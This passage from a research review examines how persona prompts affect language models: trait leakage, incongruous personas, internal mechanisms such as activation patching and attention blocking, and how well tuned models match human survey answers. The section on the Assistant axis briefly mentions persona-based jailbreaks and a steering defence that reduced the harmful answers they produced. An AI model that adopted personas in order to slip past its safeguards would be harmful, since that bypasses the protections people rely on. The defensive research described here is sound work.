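However, uniform dilution is probably not the whole explanation. If a profile weakened every trait by the same factor, the gains from one-line personas would still fit the profiles once they were all scaled by that factor. For inserted traits, gains fitted on the profiles predicted much better than those from one-line personas in four of the six pairs, by 9 to 17 points. The largest improvement in the previous section was about 3 points. There was no clear advantage in Olmo 3 or Tülu 3, or for replaced fields in any model.

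These points measure relative improvement, and the effects are tiny. In the Qwen2.5 base model, the typical effect inside a profile was 0.064 log odds, while switching from a 16-bit to a more precise 32-bit number format changed the effects by 0.079. The researchers therefore reran Qwen2.5 in 32-bit, and the share of the effect that survived fell from 5.4% to 3.3%. They ran the other five pairs only in 16-bit, so the percentages for those pairs are rough.

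### Incongruous personas

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024), an early test of unlikely combinations of attributes, defined an incongruous persona as one in which one trait makes another less likely according to survey data, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Yet in one survey of Americans, 44.5% of those who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

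Each persona combined a demographic group with a stance on an issue. Seven tuned models wrote statements that such a person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or its opposite. Its judgements closely matched those of human raters. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance, averaged over the models.

| Topic | No group stated | Stance typical of the group | Stance untypical of the group |
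|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The average gap between typical and untypical stances is 9.7 percentage points. When the models failed, they often supported the group's usual view even though the prompt called for the opposite one.

Leakage alone could produce this apparent interaction between group and stance. Suppose stating the stance shifts the log odds towards that stance by s, and stating the group shifts them towards the group's usual view by g. The total shift towards the stated stance is then s + g if the stance is typical of the group and s − g if it is untypical, so there is a gap of 2g even though the two effects only add.

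As a rough check, if the effects simply added, personas without a group should fall halfway between those with typical and untypical stances. For politics, the percentages correspond to log odds of about 2.5 for typical stances and 1.1 for untypical ones. Halfway is 1.8, or 86%, but personas without a group reached 91.6%. Naming a group therefore hurt more when it conflicted with the stance than it helped when it agreed. The meanings of the two attributes might interact, or any second attribute might slightly weaken the first. The calculation is inconclusive, partly because the averages mix seven models, one of which was already at 100% for typical political stances.

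Liu and colleagues also compared training methods in six models made from Llama 2. The models with SFT alone supported the assigned stance 81.1% of the time, those with DPO 87.8%, and those with RLHF 90.3%. The RLHF models are Llama 2-Chat, which was trained on different data from the other four, so RLHF may not explain their higher rate. The RLHF models improved most on stances associated with liberals and women. Their statements were also more alike, so they gave a narrower picture of the people described.

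The comparison between SFT and DPO is better controlled because these models belong to one family, Tulu 2. With DPO, the gap between typical and untypical political stances fell from 26.2 to 24.0 percentage points in the smaller model and from 10.7 to 9.1 in the larger one. Both gaps grew slightly when measured in log odds, so whether DPO made the models better at incongruous personas depends on the scale used.

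All seven models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether base models also struggle with incongruous personas. The "Base" column in the results table refers to personas without a demographic group. The models also date from 2023, and GPT-3.5, the strongest of them, had a clear gap only for politics.

### From two attributes to 26

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, did include base models. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. At each step, they measured how far apart the personas were in the model's final-layer internal states, rather than in its answers, averaged over a set of questions about tastes and attitudes.

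| Model | Version | Age and gender | All five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| | Tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B | Base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| | Tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| | Tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

Adding detail to persona prompts made the personas more alike. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this "persona manifold collapse" and conclude that tuning makes it worse.

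The percentages support that reading, but the distances suggest that tuning may instead have exaggerated the difference between, say, a young woman and an old man when no other attributes are given, and left detailed personas much as they were. With all five attributes, the personas are about equally spread out in the base and tuned versions of each model. The versions differ mainly on simple personas, which are much further apart in the tuned versions.

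To check whether prompt length explained the weak traits inside full profiles, the researchers described the same attributes in 12 to 2,050 tokens. In the tuned Qwen 72B, the distance was 9.9 for the shortest version and 15.4 for the longest, with no steady decline in between. They infer that the attributes interfere with one another. But a longer description of the same attributes reinforces them, whereas a new attribute competes with them for weight. The check therefore rules out length itself, but dilution by additional attributes could still explain the weak traits.

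They also searched for combinations of attributes that brought the model's answers closer to people's. In moral dilemmas, the tuned Qwen 72B matched people's answers well when given gender and politics together, and poorly when given politics and religion. This was not a test of interaction, because nobody compared the combinations with the sum of their separate effects. A search over many combinations will also find a best and a worst one even if all the differences are noise. Personas built from the good combinations were further apart inside the model than those built from the bad ones (15.8 against 5.9), but the two sets contain different attributes, and gender may simply have a larger effect than religion.

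Studies of models' answers show that the loss of variety depends on the task. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight tuned models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, political ideology and hobbies. Using these personas, the models completed a personality questionnaire and judged 131 moral scenarios, all on five-point scales.

For each question, the researchers calculated how many of the five options the personas effectively used. With p for the share of personas that chose each option, this is

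E = 1 / Σp²

E is 5 if the personas spread evenly over the options and 1 if they all give the same answer. If half choose one option and half choose another, E is 2.

| Model | Personality | Moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| People | 3.69 | not measured |

CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further trained on characters from literature. It gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time on the personality questionnaire, but its answers to the moral scenarios were the most varied of all the models. The additional training thus reduced variety on one task and increased it on the other, so a researcher who tested only one would misjudge the model.

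Answers can vary even if the personas have no effect, though, since a model that answered at random would score close to 5. In every model, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements. This is somewhat weaker evidence against a persona effect than it seems, because one attribute out of 26 may account for little of the variation anyway, and there were no human answers to these scenarios for comparison. On the personality questionnaire, by contrast, the order of the personas' scores in Qwen3-32B closely matched the order of their assigned trait levels, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

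These two results concern different attributes, personality traits and political ideology, so the contrast between them could reflect the attributes as much as the tasks. A test of the interaction would measure the same attribute on both tasks.

Xiao and colleagues point out that all of their models were already instruction-tuned, so their before-and-after comparisons measure only the effect of the additional role-play training. These results therefore don't show the effect of instruction tuning either.

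### Survey respondents with eight attributes

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller description of a respondent produces a more accurate answer, as researchers who simulate surveys often assume. They used the American part of the World Values Survey and described each respondent by up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two chat models answered 31 questions as each respondent, and also without any persona.

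The personas barely changed how often the models matched the real respondent's answer. The share of matches went from 37.0 to 36.6% in Llama 2 13B and from 39.1 to 39.8% in Qwen3 4B, compared with 27.3% for random guessing. Neither change was statistically significant. A persona can still alter many individual answers without changing these averages if it corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong.

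Accuracy changed little on most questions but a lot on a few, such as one about confidence in the United Nations. Among groups of respondents, the largest changes tended to be in small groups. Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas shift errors between questions and groups. They may be right, but we would expect some of this unevenness from chance. For example, the survey included only four farm owners, and Qwen3's accuracy for them rose by about six percentage points, or roughly seven answers.

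The experiment compared personas containing all the available attributes with no persona, so it can't show which attributes mattered or whether any interacted. It also doesn't show how a base model would have performed, because both models were tuned.

Choosing attributes well seems to matter more than having many of them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the few consistent findings about persona prompts. It cites a study that predicted people's opinions from other opinions they had expressed. The three opinions most similar to the question worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined.

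They hypothesize that personas help most on questthat divide people. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model's default answer is probably already right, and a persona can only make it less accurate. When opinions vary, the model needs to know something about the respondent. This would be an interaction between the persona and the question, and would help explain why personas show so little effect when results are averaged over many questions.

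In a marketing experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, more detail seemed to make predictions less accurate. Personas with only an age and a gender were 70.0% accurate at predicting whether an email would get many clicks, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles. The detailed profiles also described different people, so the number of attributes may not explain the difference.

### Personality traits and ability

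A persona can also change how well a model performs a task, and the change may depend on the task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They looked for neurons, the units inside each layer, whose activity differed between text expressing a high and a low level of a personality trait. They then boosted or suppressed these neurons while the model worked, instead of using persona prompts. They tested five traits, each at a high and a low setting, for a total of ten conditions.

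In four tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten conditions raised the average score on IFEval by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. All ten conditions also lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered it the most, by 39.5 points.

Opposite personalities oddly had the same kind of effect. If both high and low extraversion improve instruction following, the improvement can't be due to extraversion. On IFEval, the ten conditions were within 4.2 points of each other, a small difference compared with the improvement they shared. The effect that depends so clearly on the task is therefore the effect of steering the model at all. Interfering with a similar number of unrelated neurons might do the same, and a comparison with the unsteered model can't rule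 that out.

The difference between high and low settings is more informative about the traits. For openness, the difference had the same direction in 90.5% of the combinations of model and task, with the high setting usually ahead, so the direction of this trait's effect hardly depends on the task. For neuroticism, the figure was only 57.1%, which is close to chance. Its effect may reverse between tasks, or it may be too small to measure.

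Chen and colleagues tested the steered models against the unsteered ones, which shows that steering had effects but not that the effects differed between tasks. Some indirect evidence suggests that they did. A method that picked a personality for each question did better than the best single personality used throughout, which could not have happened if one personality had been best for every question.

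Ordinary role prompts produced nearly the opposite result for instruction following. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which the user had assigned the chatbot a role. They wrote each request with and without the role and added the same checkable constraints to both versions. In one example, a model playing a cardiologist has to write a guideline on heart failure without commas. Another language model continued each conversation for three to five turns.

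The table shows how much each score changed when the prompt included the role, in percentage points of its scale. A language model scored everything except instruction following against the same checklist for both versions.

| Model | Instruction following | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | No unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 |
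| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 |

Ji and colleagues present this as a trade-off between expertise and reliability. All eight models in the study followed instructions less well with a role, but the gain in expert depth varied greatly. The trade-off describes the Qwen models well, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B gained almost no expert depth. The change in unsupported details was small for every model, and two did slightly better with a role.

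Strictly speaking, these are several effects on the same responses, not an interaction between persona and task. Their scales also differ, so only the signs of the changes can be compared. Opposite signs show that a role doesn't simply make a response better or worse overall. But the study compares having a role with having none, so it doesn't show whether a cardiologist persona breaks the ban on commas more often than a lawyer persona would, or whether any extra sentence about the user's expectations would make the model more likely to break it.

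The results on instruction following probably differ because the studies used different methods. One study altered neurons, and the other added a role to the prompt and continued the conversation for several turns. Neither result supports a general claim that personas help or harm instruction following.

Neither study included a base model, so neither shows whether tuning created these differences between tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on opinions, everyday choices and social judgements, so their results don't show how instruction tuning changes a persona's effect on reasoning.

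## How a persona reaches the answer inside the network

The persona effects described so far are differences between answers, and two models can produce the same difference in different ways. With open models, researchers can change the numbers inside the network while it runs and see whether the persona still affects the answer. These experiments could show whether instruction tuning creates new links between personas and answers or strengthens old ones, but nearly all have used only tuned models.

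### Hidden states and attention

A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that a layer computes for one position in the text. Each layer updates it in two steps. Attention adds information from earlier positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each position supplies attention with a key and a value. The keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the layer averages the values using those weights. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel. Because MLPs never mix positions, only attention can carry a persona from its place in the prompt to the position where the answer begins.

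### From the persona word to the answer

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) ran a model on two prompts and copied the output of one component from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, the component carries information that affects the answer. Their personas differed by a single word, as in "Asian student" and "good student", and the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For each of ten pairs of personas, they picked questions that the model got right as one student and wrong as the other, then copied component outputs from the correct run into the incorrect one.

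In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the copies helped most in MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP layer, copying the output at the persona word alone worked almost as well as copying it at every position. These early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so later components must pass on their contribution. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer description, which attention in the middle layers carries towards the answer.

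However, the probability of the correct answer was only about 0.3 percentage points lower for students described negatively than for those described positively. The model was therefore probably nearly undecided on most of the selected questions, and a persona with a stronger effect on answers might act through a different path in the network.

Other studies locate personas elsewhere in the network. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave three tuned models statements typical of 14 kinds of people, such as utilitarians and conservatives, and found that the hidden states differed most in the final third of the layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports a sharp change at one attention layer, the 14th in a Llama model and the 20th in a Qwen model.

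These findings don't necessarily conflict, because information can be easy to detect in a layer where the model doesn't use it. In Mistral-Small-3.1, for example, Ren and colleagues found that a classifier at one position in layer 31 of 40 could tell with 99.6% accuracy what the prompt stated about the user's other preference. But replacing the whole hidden state there with one from a prompt stating the opposite preference had no effect on the answers. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) also separates how closely a model's states match a persona from whether the output expresses it.

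### Adding a persona to a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, applied the difference of differences to hidden states. Four prompts combined either a baseline persona ("a thoughtful person") or an assigned one, such as Karl Marx or Yoda, with either a baseline task (giving advice on a difficult decision) or an assigned one, such as writing a haiku about Monday mornings. With h for the hidden state at a given layer and position, the shifts are

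persona shift = h(persona only) − h(baseline)

task shift = h(task only) − h(baseline)

combined shift = h(both) − h(baseline)

The interaction is the shift from the persona and task together minus the shifts from each alone. To see how much it matters, Xu removed it from one hidden state while the model processed the prompt with both the persona and the task, replacing that state with the baseline state plus the two separate shifts. Xu then compared the probabilities of the next ten tokens with those the model gives without the replacement.

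The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the usual probability of a token and q for its probability after the replacement, it is

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. A change from 50/50 to 60/40 between two tokens gives 0.02, and a change from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.51. The table shows the median divergence over 12 combinations of persona and task in the tuned Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.

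| Layer | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 18 | 1.371 | – | – |

In the early and middle layers, the sum of the two shifts works almost as well as the real hidden state, but by layer 18 it no longer does. In two small tuned Qwen models, the median for the same combinations stayed below 0.12 in every layer reported. The pattern was similar with eight longer personas and six tasks.

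A low divergence doesn't prove that the network simply adds the persona to the task, because the persona text is still in the prompt and later layers can use it again. One of Xu's controls suggests that they do. Xu counted how many of 24 answers contained a term typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. The count was 16 without any intervention, 14 with the additive replacement in layer 14, and 15 when Xu subtracted the persona shift. Without the persona text, it was only one. Since removing the persona shift from that hidden state changed the count so little, the success of the additive replacement isn't strong evidence for addition.

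Xu also removed the persona text from the prompt and tried to supply the persona through the hidden state. With no replacement, the median divergence from the answer to the full persona prompt was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction in layer 14 reduced it only to 2.84. Inserting the real hidden state from the persona prompt, which includes any interaction, reduced it only to 2.64, so errors in the additive prediction explain little of the failure. Inserting the prediction in up to nine layers at once didn't help either. The model evidently keeps attending to the persona text as it writes, and one hidden state at the end of the prompt can't replace that text.

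### When a large interaction has little effect

Deleting an interaction can leave the output nearly unchanged even when the interaction is large. In layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, at the first generated token, the combined shift and the sum of the separate shifts had a median cosine of 0.935, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. At that cosine, the interaction, which is the difference between the two, must be at least √(1 − 0.935²) ≈ 0.35 times as long as the combined shift. Deleting it produced a divergence of only 0.049.

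One possible reason is that the output depends on only some directions in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, and only the first affects the log odds of A over B:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Persona shift | 1.0 | 0 |
| Task shift | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Combined shift | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 3.0 |

The interaction is longer than either separate shift, but the log odds rise by exactly 1.5, as addition predicts.

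Xu suggests another reason but does not test it. Before each step, the network rescales the hidden state to a standard length. If that length is 1, the states (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so rescaling removes any interaction that only makes a state longer.

Conversely, a small interaction in the right direction can change an answer. The same caution applies to the distances that Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured between detailed personas, because personas can move closer together in the hidden states without giving more similar answers.

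### Two routes for leakage

Ren and colleagues used attention to study why a statement such as "no consistent leaning in colour saturation" fails to stop a risk-seeking persona from affecting colour choices. Their prompts describe the user's attitude to risk before giving the neutral statement, and list the options last. The persona could affect the choice indirectly, by changing how the model encodes the neutral statement, which the options then draw on. Or it could do so by a direct route, in which the options and the final instruction draw on the risk description.

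The researchers blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero. The table shows leakage on 80 non-target questions, measured by total variation distance (TV).

| Model | Nothing blocked | Indirect route blocked | Direct route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.505 | 0.347 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.400 | 0.479 | 0.049 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.295 | 0.461 | 0.049 |
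| OLMo-2-32B | 0.253 | 0.302 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.188 | 0.429 | 0.034 |

Blocking the direct route cut leakage by 72.1 to 87.8%, and the models could still report the neutral preference almost perfectly. Blocking the indirect route reduced leakage in Gemma-2 but increased it in the other four models. Blocking randomly chosen heads or stretches of text had weak or inconsistent effects.

The direct route includes every attention link from the options and the final instruction back to the risk description, so a large drop is not surprising. The result for the indirect route is more informative because it shows that leakage doesn't depend on the persona distorting the neutral statement. The hidden states are consistent with this. Before the options appeared, changing the persona barely moved the states along the direction that separates the two options, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. After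 the model had processed a vivid and a muted option, the cosines were 0.64 to 0.95. The persona's link to colour therefore seems to affect the choice only when there are options to compare.

Blocking the direct route would be a good remedy if it left the intended effect alone. Ren and colleagues ranked the heads by how much they contributed to leakage and blocked them in that order. These are averages over the five models:

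| Share of heads blocked | Leakage | Intended effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 0.226 | 0.904 |
| 10% | 0.161 | 0.709 |
| 20% | 0.096 | 0.518 |
| All | 0.065 | 0.029 |

Fully blocking the route left only 2.9% of the persona's intended effect on the questions about risk and patience. The model needs the risk description to choose an investment, and it uses much the same heads to choose a phone case. Partial blocking may be even less selective than the table suggests, because the intended effect usually started near its maximum in probability and could shrink considerably in log odds before the retention figure fell.

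Another experiment shows that leakage can be separated from the intended effect in at least one answer format. When models answered on a seven-point scale, Ren and colleagues removed four directions from the late hidden states, chosen to capture leakage but not the intended effect. In eight models, this removed 56 to 86% of the leakage and kept 86 to 99% of the intended effect. For choices between two options, removing the same directions eliminated only 13 to 31% of the leakage. Their explanation is that a rating always uses the same scale, while a choice requires a new comparison for each pair of options. The route by which a persona affects answers in one format may therefore not apply to another.

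### How a stated preference overrides the persona

Leakage nearly vanishes when the prompt states a strong preference for muted colours instead of neutrality about colour. The stated preference might make the model pay less attention to the risk description, or it might add something that outweighs the description. Ren and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by running the prompt with the neutral statement and replacing one part of its attention calculation with the same part from the prompt with the stated preference.

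Borrowing only the attention weights reduced leakage by 6 to 36% in four models and increased it by 36% in Qwen2.5. Borrowing only the values reduced leakage by 87 to 99% in all five models and kept at least 91.6% of the intended effect. The stated preference therefore works mainly through the content it adds, which dominates the comparison even though the options can still draw on the risk description.

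On the vivid-or-muted questions, a stated preference raised the log odds of the preferred option by 6 to 37, depending on the model. In OLMo-2, the increase was 8.8, about three times the 2.95 effect of changing the persona under neutrality.

The persona effect also shrank, to 0.36 in OLMo-2 and to between 0.09 and 0.72 across the five models. A neutral statement causes neither change, because it favours no option and so does not counteract the persona's influence.

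Low leakage isn't always a sign of control. Under neutrality, Qwen2.5 already favoured one side by about 11 log odds on these questions, so the persona could do little to change its choice. Some of the interventions weakened that preference, which would explain why leakage rose when the researchers blocked the indirect route.

### The Assistant axis

In a tuned model, an assigned persona also has to displace the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that marks the Assistant in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions as the default Assistant and as up to 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts. This direction, the Assistant axis, is the average hidden state for the default answers minus the average for the characters that the model fully played.

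Adding or subtracting this direction while the model writes changes how readily it takes on a role. When Qwen3 was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that developed it. After the researchers pushed its states away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Limiting how far the states could move from the Assistant cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, without lowering overall scores on capability tests.

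Lu and colleagues also took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Before tuning, the direction therefore already represents helpful human professionals rather than an AI, which fits the persona selection model.

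For Gemma, the researchers also compared the main directions along which characters differ. The top three had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the base and tuned versions. The base model was given answers the tuned model had written, so the comparison shows that both versions represent a pirate's words similarly. It doesn't show that a prompt to be a pirate would put the base model in the same state.

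### Persona directions before and after tuning

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, come closest to following a persona from a base model into its tuned versions. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in Olmo 3 7B. For each trait, the base model continued descriptions of a character called Alex who had either the trait or its opposite. They used the difference between the average hidden states in the two cases as a direction for the trait, then added it to other checkpoints.

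Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from the base model still increased the traits in the SFT, DPO and final versions. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity near zero.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that tuning only changes how strongly a persona is expressed, though their results suggest that the change is uneven, much like the gains in Zhou and colleagues' study. After SFT, steering had less effect on impoliteness but more on the other three traits. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened at the DPO stage, even though DPO made prompted persona effects in Olmo 3 larger on average. These two results are compatible, since preference training may suppress harmful traits while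 strengthening ordinary ones. In a second model, Apertus-8B, tuning suppressed the traits less overall, but most of the base model's directions for evil had almost no effect after tuning.

These experiments show that a tuned model still responds to a direction inserted from its base model. They don't show that a persona prompt normally works through that direction, or that the same attention heads carry it to the answer.

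### Built, moved or strengthened

Poonia and Jain, Cintas and colleagues, and Xu studied only tuned models, as did Ren and colleagues in their attention experiments. To find out how tuning affects the route from persona to answer, researchers would have to block or patch the same components in the base and tuned checkpoints of the same model.

Suppose that a persona shifts a base model's answer by 0.8 log odds, and that the whole shift passes through a group of attention heads in the middle layers. Blocking a group of later heads makes no difference. After tuning, the same test could give any of these results:

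| What tuning did | Shift through middle heads | Shift through later heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened the route | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Moved the route | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Built a second route | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The total is 2.4 whether the persona strengthens an existing route or adds a new one, so the answers alone can't show which happened. They also can't show that a route has moved if the total stays at 0.8. Real contributions may not add up this neatly, since other heads can compensate for blocked ones.

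Both models would need to process the same text in at least one condition. If only the tuned model gets a chat template, a route through the template's markers will look new even if the base model could have used it. The base model would also need to show a measurable persona effect on the chosen questions, because blocking can't locate an effect that doesn't exist. Measuring the shifts in log odds would prevent a ceiling effect from being mistaken for a blocked route.

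## Whether tuning brings persona answers closer to real people's

A tuned model often responds more strongly to a persona than its base model does, but a stronger response can make its answers less like those of the people described. To match real people, a model must also both reproduce the spread of answers within a group and predict what individual members will say, and it may do the first but not the second.

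Suppose that 60% of younger people and 45% of older people support a new tax. Here are some invented answers from two models:

| | Younger | Older | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 45% | 0.681 |
| Base model | 54% | 52% | 0.689 |
| Tuned model | 95% | 20% | 1.038 |
| Tuned model, log odds divided by 8 | 59% | 46% | 0.681 |

Age shifts the tuned model's answer by 75 percentage points and the base model's by only 2. The real difference is 15. With h for the share of people who say yes and p for the model's probability of yes, the loss for each group is

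loss = −h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p)

The loss is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Predicting the exact shares would give the lowest possible loss, 0.681, and predicting 50% every time would give 0.693. The tuned model does much worse than that, even though it correctly identifies which group is more supportive, because it is overconfident. A temperature of 8 almost completely corrects this.

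A persona can be accurate about a group and still be almost useless for predicting its individual members. If the two groups are equally large, a forecaster who knows only that 52.5% of everyone supports the tax has a loss of 0.692. Also knowing each person's age, and exactly how age relates to support, lowers that loss by only 0.011.

### Responsiveness and fit in opinion surveys

Zhou and colleagues compared models with people on 84 two-answer questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys. Each prompt described an adult living in the United States by either age group or sex. In each of eight model families, they picked the checkpoint whose answers differed most between groups and the one whose answers fit people's best, then tested both on new questions. The table shows how much higher the first checkpoint's loss was than the second's, before and after calibration.

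| Family | Extra loss | Interval | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.261 | 0.892 to 1.649 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 0.751 | 0.573 to 0.956 | −0.002 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.611 | 0.421 to 0.823 | 0.000 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.233 | 0.149 to 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.215 | 0.138 to 0.302 | 0.000 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.145 | 0.092 to 0.200 | −0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.070 | −0.032 to 0.181 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.000 | −0.005 to 0.065 | 0.004 |

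In six of the eight families, the checkpoint that responded more strongly to personas was clearly worse at matching real people's answers. It was always a tuned checkpoint, so the comparison can't show whether strong persona effects cause a poor fit or merely accompany it. Qwen3.5 is the only family in which the tuned model also fit best, and tuning barely changed its responsiveness.

An extra loss above 1 nat is very large, since giving each of two possible answers equal probability produces a total loss of only 0.693. A model can reach it only by giving almost no probability to answers that many people chose. Calibration, here fitting one temperature per checkpoint to people's answers, removed nearly all of the extra loss, and answers to 32 questions were enough to fit the temperature. The base model's temperature was a poor substitute, as using it after tuning added about 0.04 nats in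 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

Changing the temperature cannot correct the order of the groups. If a model's answers show older people as more supportive of the tax than younger people, dividing its log odds by any positive number leaves them more supportive. Zhou and colleagues tested the order of groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, metropolitan residence and volunteering. They found 141 clear group differences of at least five percentage points in one half of the respondents and used the other half to check the direction.

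The two halves agreed on the direction 95% of the time. The tuned models got the direction right 57 to 70% of the time and the base models 54 to 70%; guessing would give 50%. Tuning clearly helped only Llama 3.1, which rose from 53.5% to 69.5%. Tülu 3, which shares that base model, reached 61.0%, but that improvement could be due to chance.

After calibration, the tuned models closed only 12 to 29% of the gap in loss between a coin toss and a perfect match. Calibration may bring base and tuned models equally close to people's answers, but on these attributes both are still far off.

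### Questions on which people agree or disagree

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, reached a more favourable result for tuning. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and asked 45 models to reproduce each group's answers. Their score uses total variation distance (TV):

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform))

A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores about 0. The formula divides by the average distance for the whole dataset because it would otherwise break down when people's answers are themselves uniform. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning.

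The benefit of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all options are equally popular. Across 13 pairs, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which with two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The correlation between entropy and the average gain was −0.942, though single questions will follow the trend less closely than averages.

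A further analysis divided the effect of tuning into two parts. The tuned models lost 1.74 points because their answers were narrower and gained 6.46 from everything else about tuning, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues think the gain comes from better instruction following. But the tuned models wrote out percentages, while the base models' percentages came from token probabilities, so the gain may partly reflect that difference.

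They also offer a theoretical reason for the narrowing. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving little probability to something people write, so a base model has to cover minority views. Preference training rewards some answers over others. Ideally, as in DPO's formula, it shifts the log odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by β. If a base model gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, and A's reward is higher by 2β, the log odds of A rise from 0.41 to 2.41 and its probability rises to 92%. That would improve the fit to people's answers if nearly everyone chose A, but worsen it if people were split 60 to 40.

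Model size partly explains the apparent conflict with the OpinionQA results. Zhou and colleagues ran their persona experiments on checkpoints with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In SimBench, tuned models generally did better than their base versions only above about 10 billion parameters, and the OLMo-2 base model was still ahead at 13 billion.

The two measures also treat overconfidence differently, as these invented answers show:

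| | People | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A when most people agree | 95% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Share choosing A when people are divided | 60% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Average TV | 0 | 0.275 | 0.224 |
| Average loss | 0.436 | 0.693 | 1.555 |

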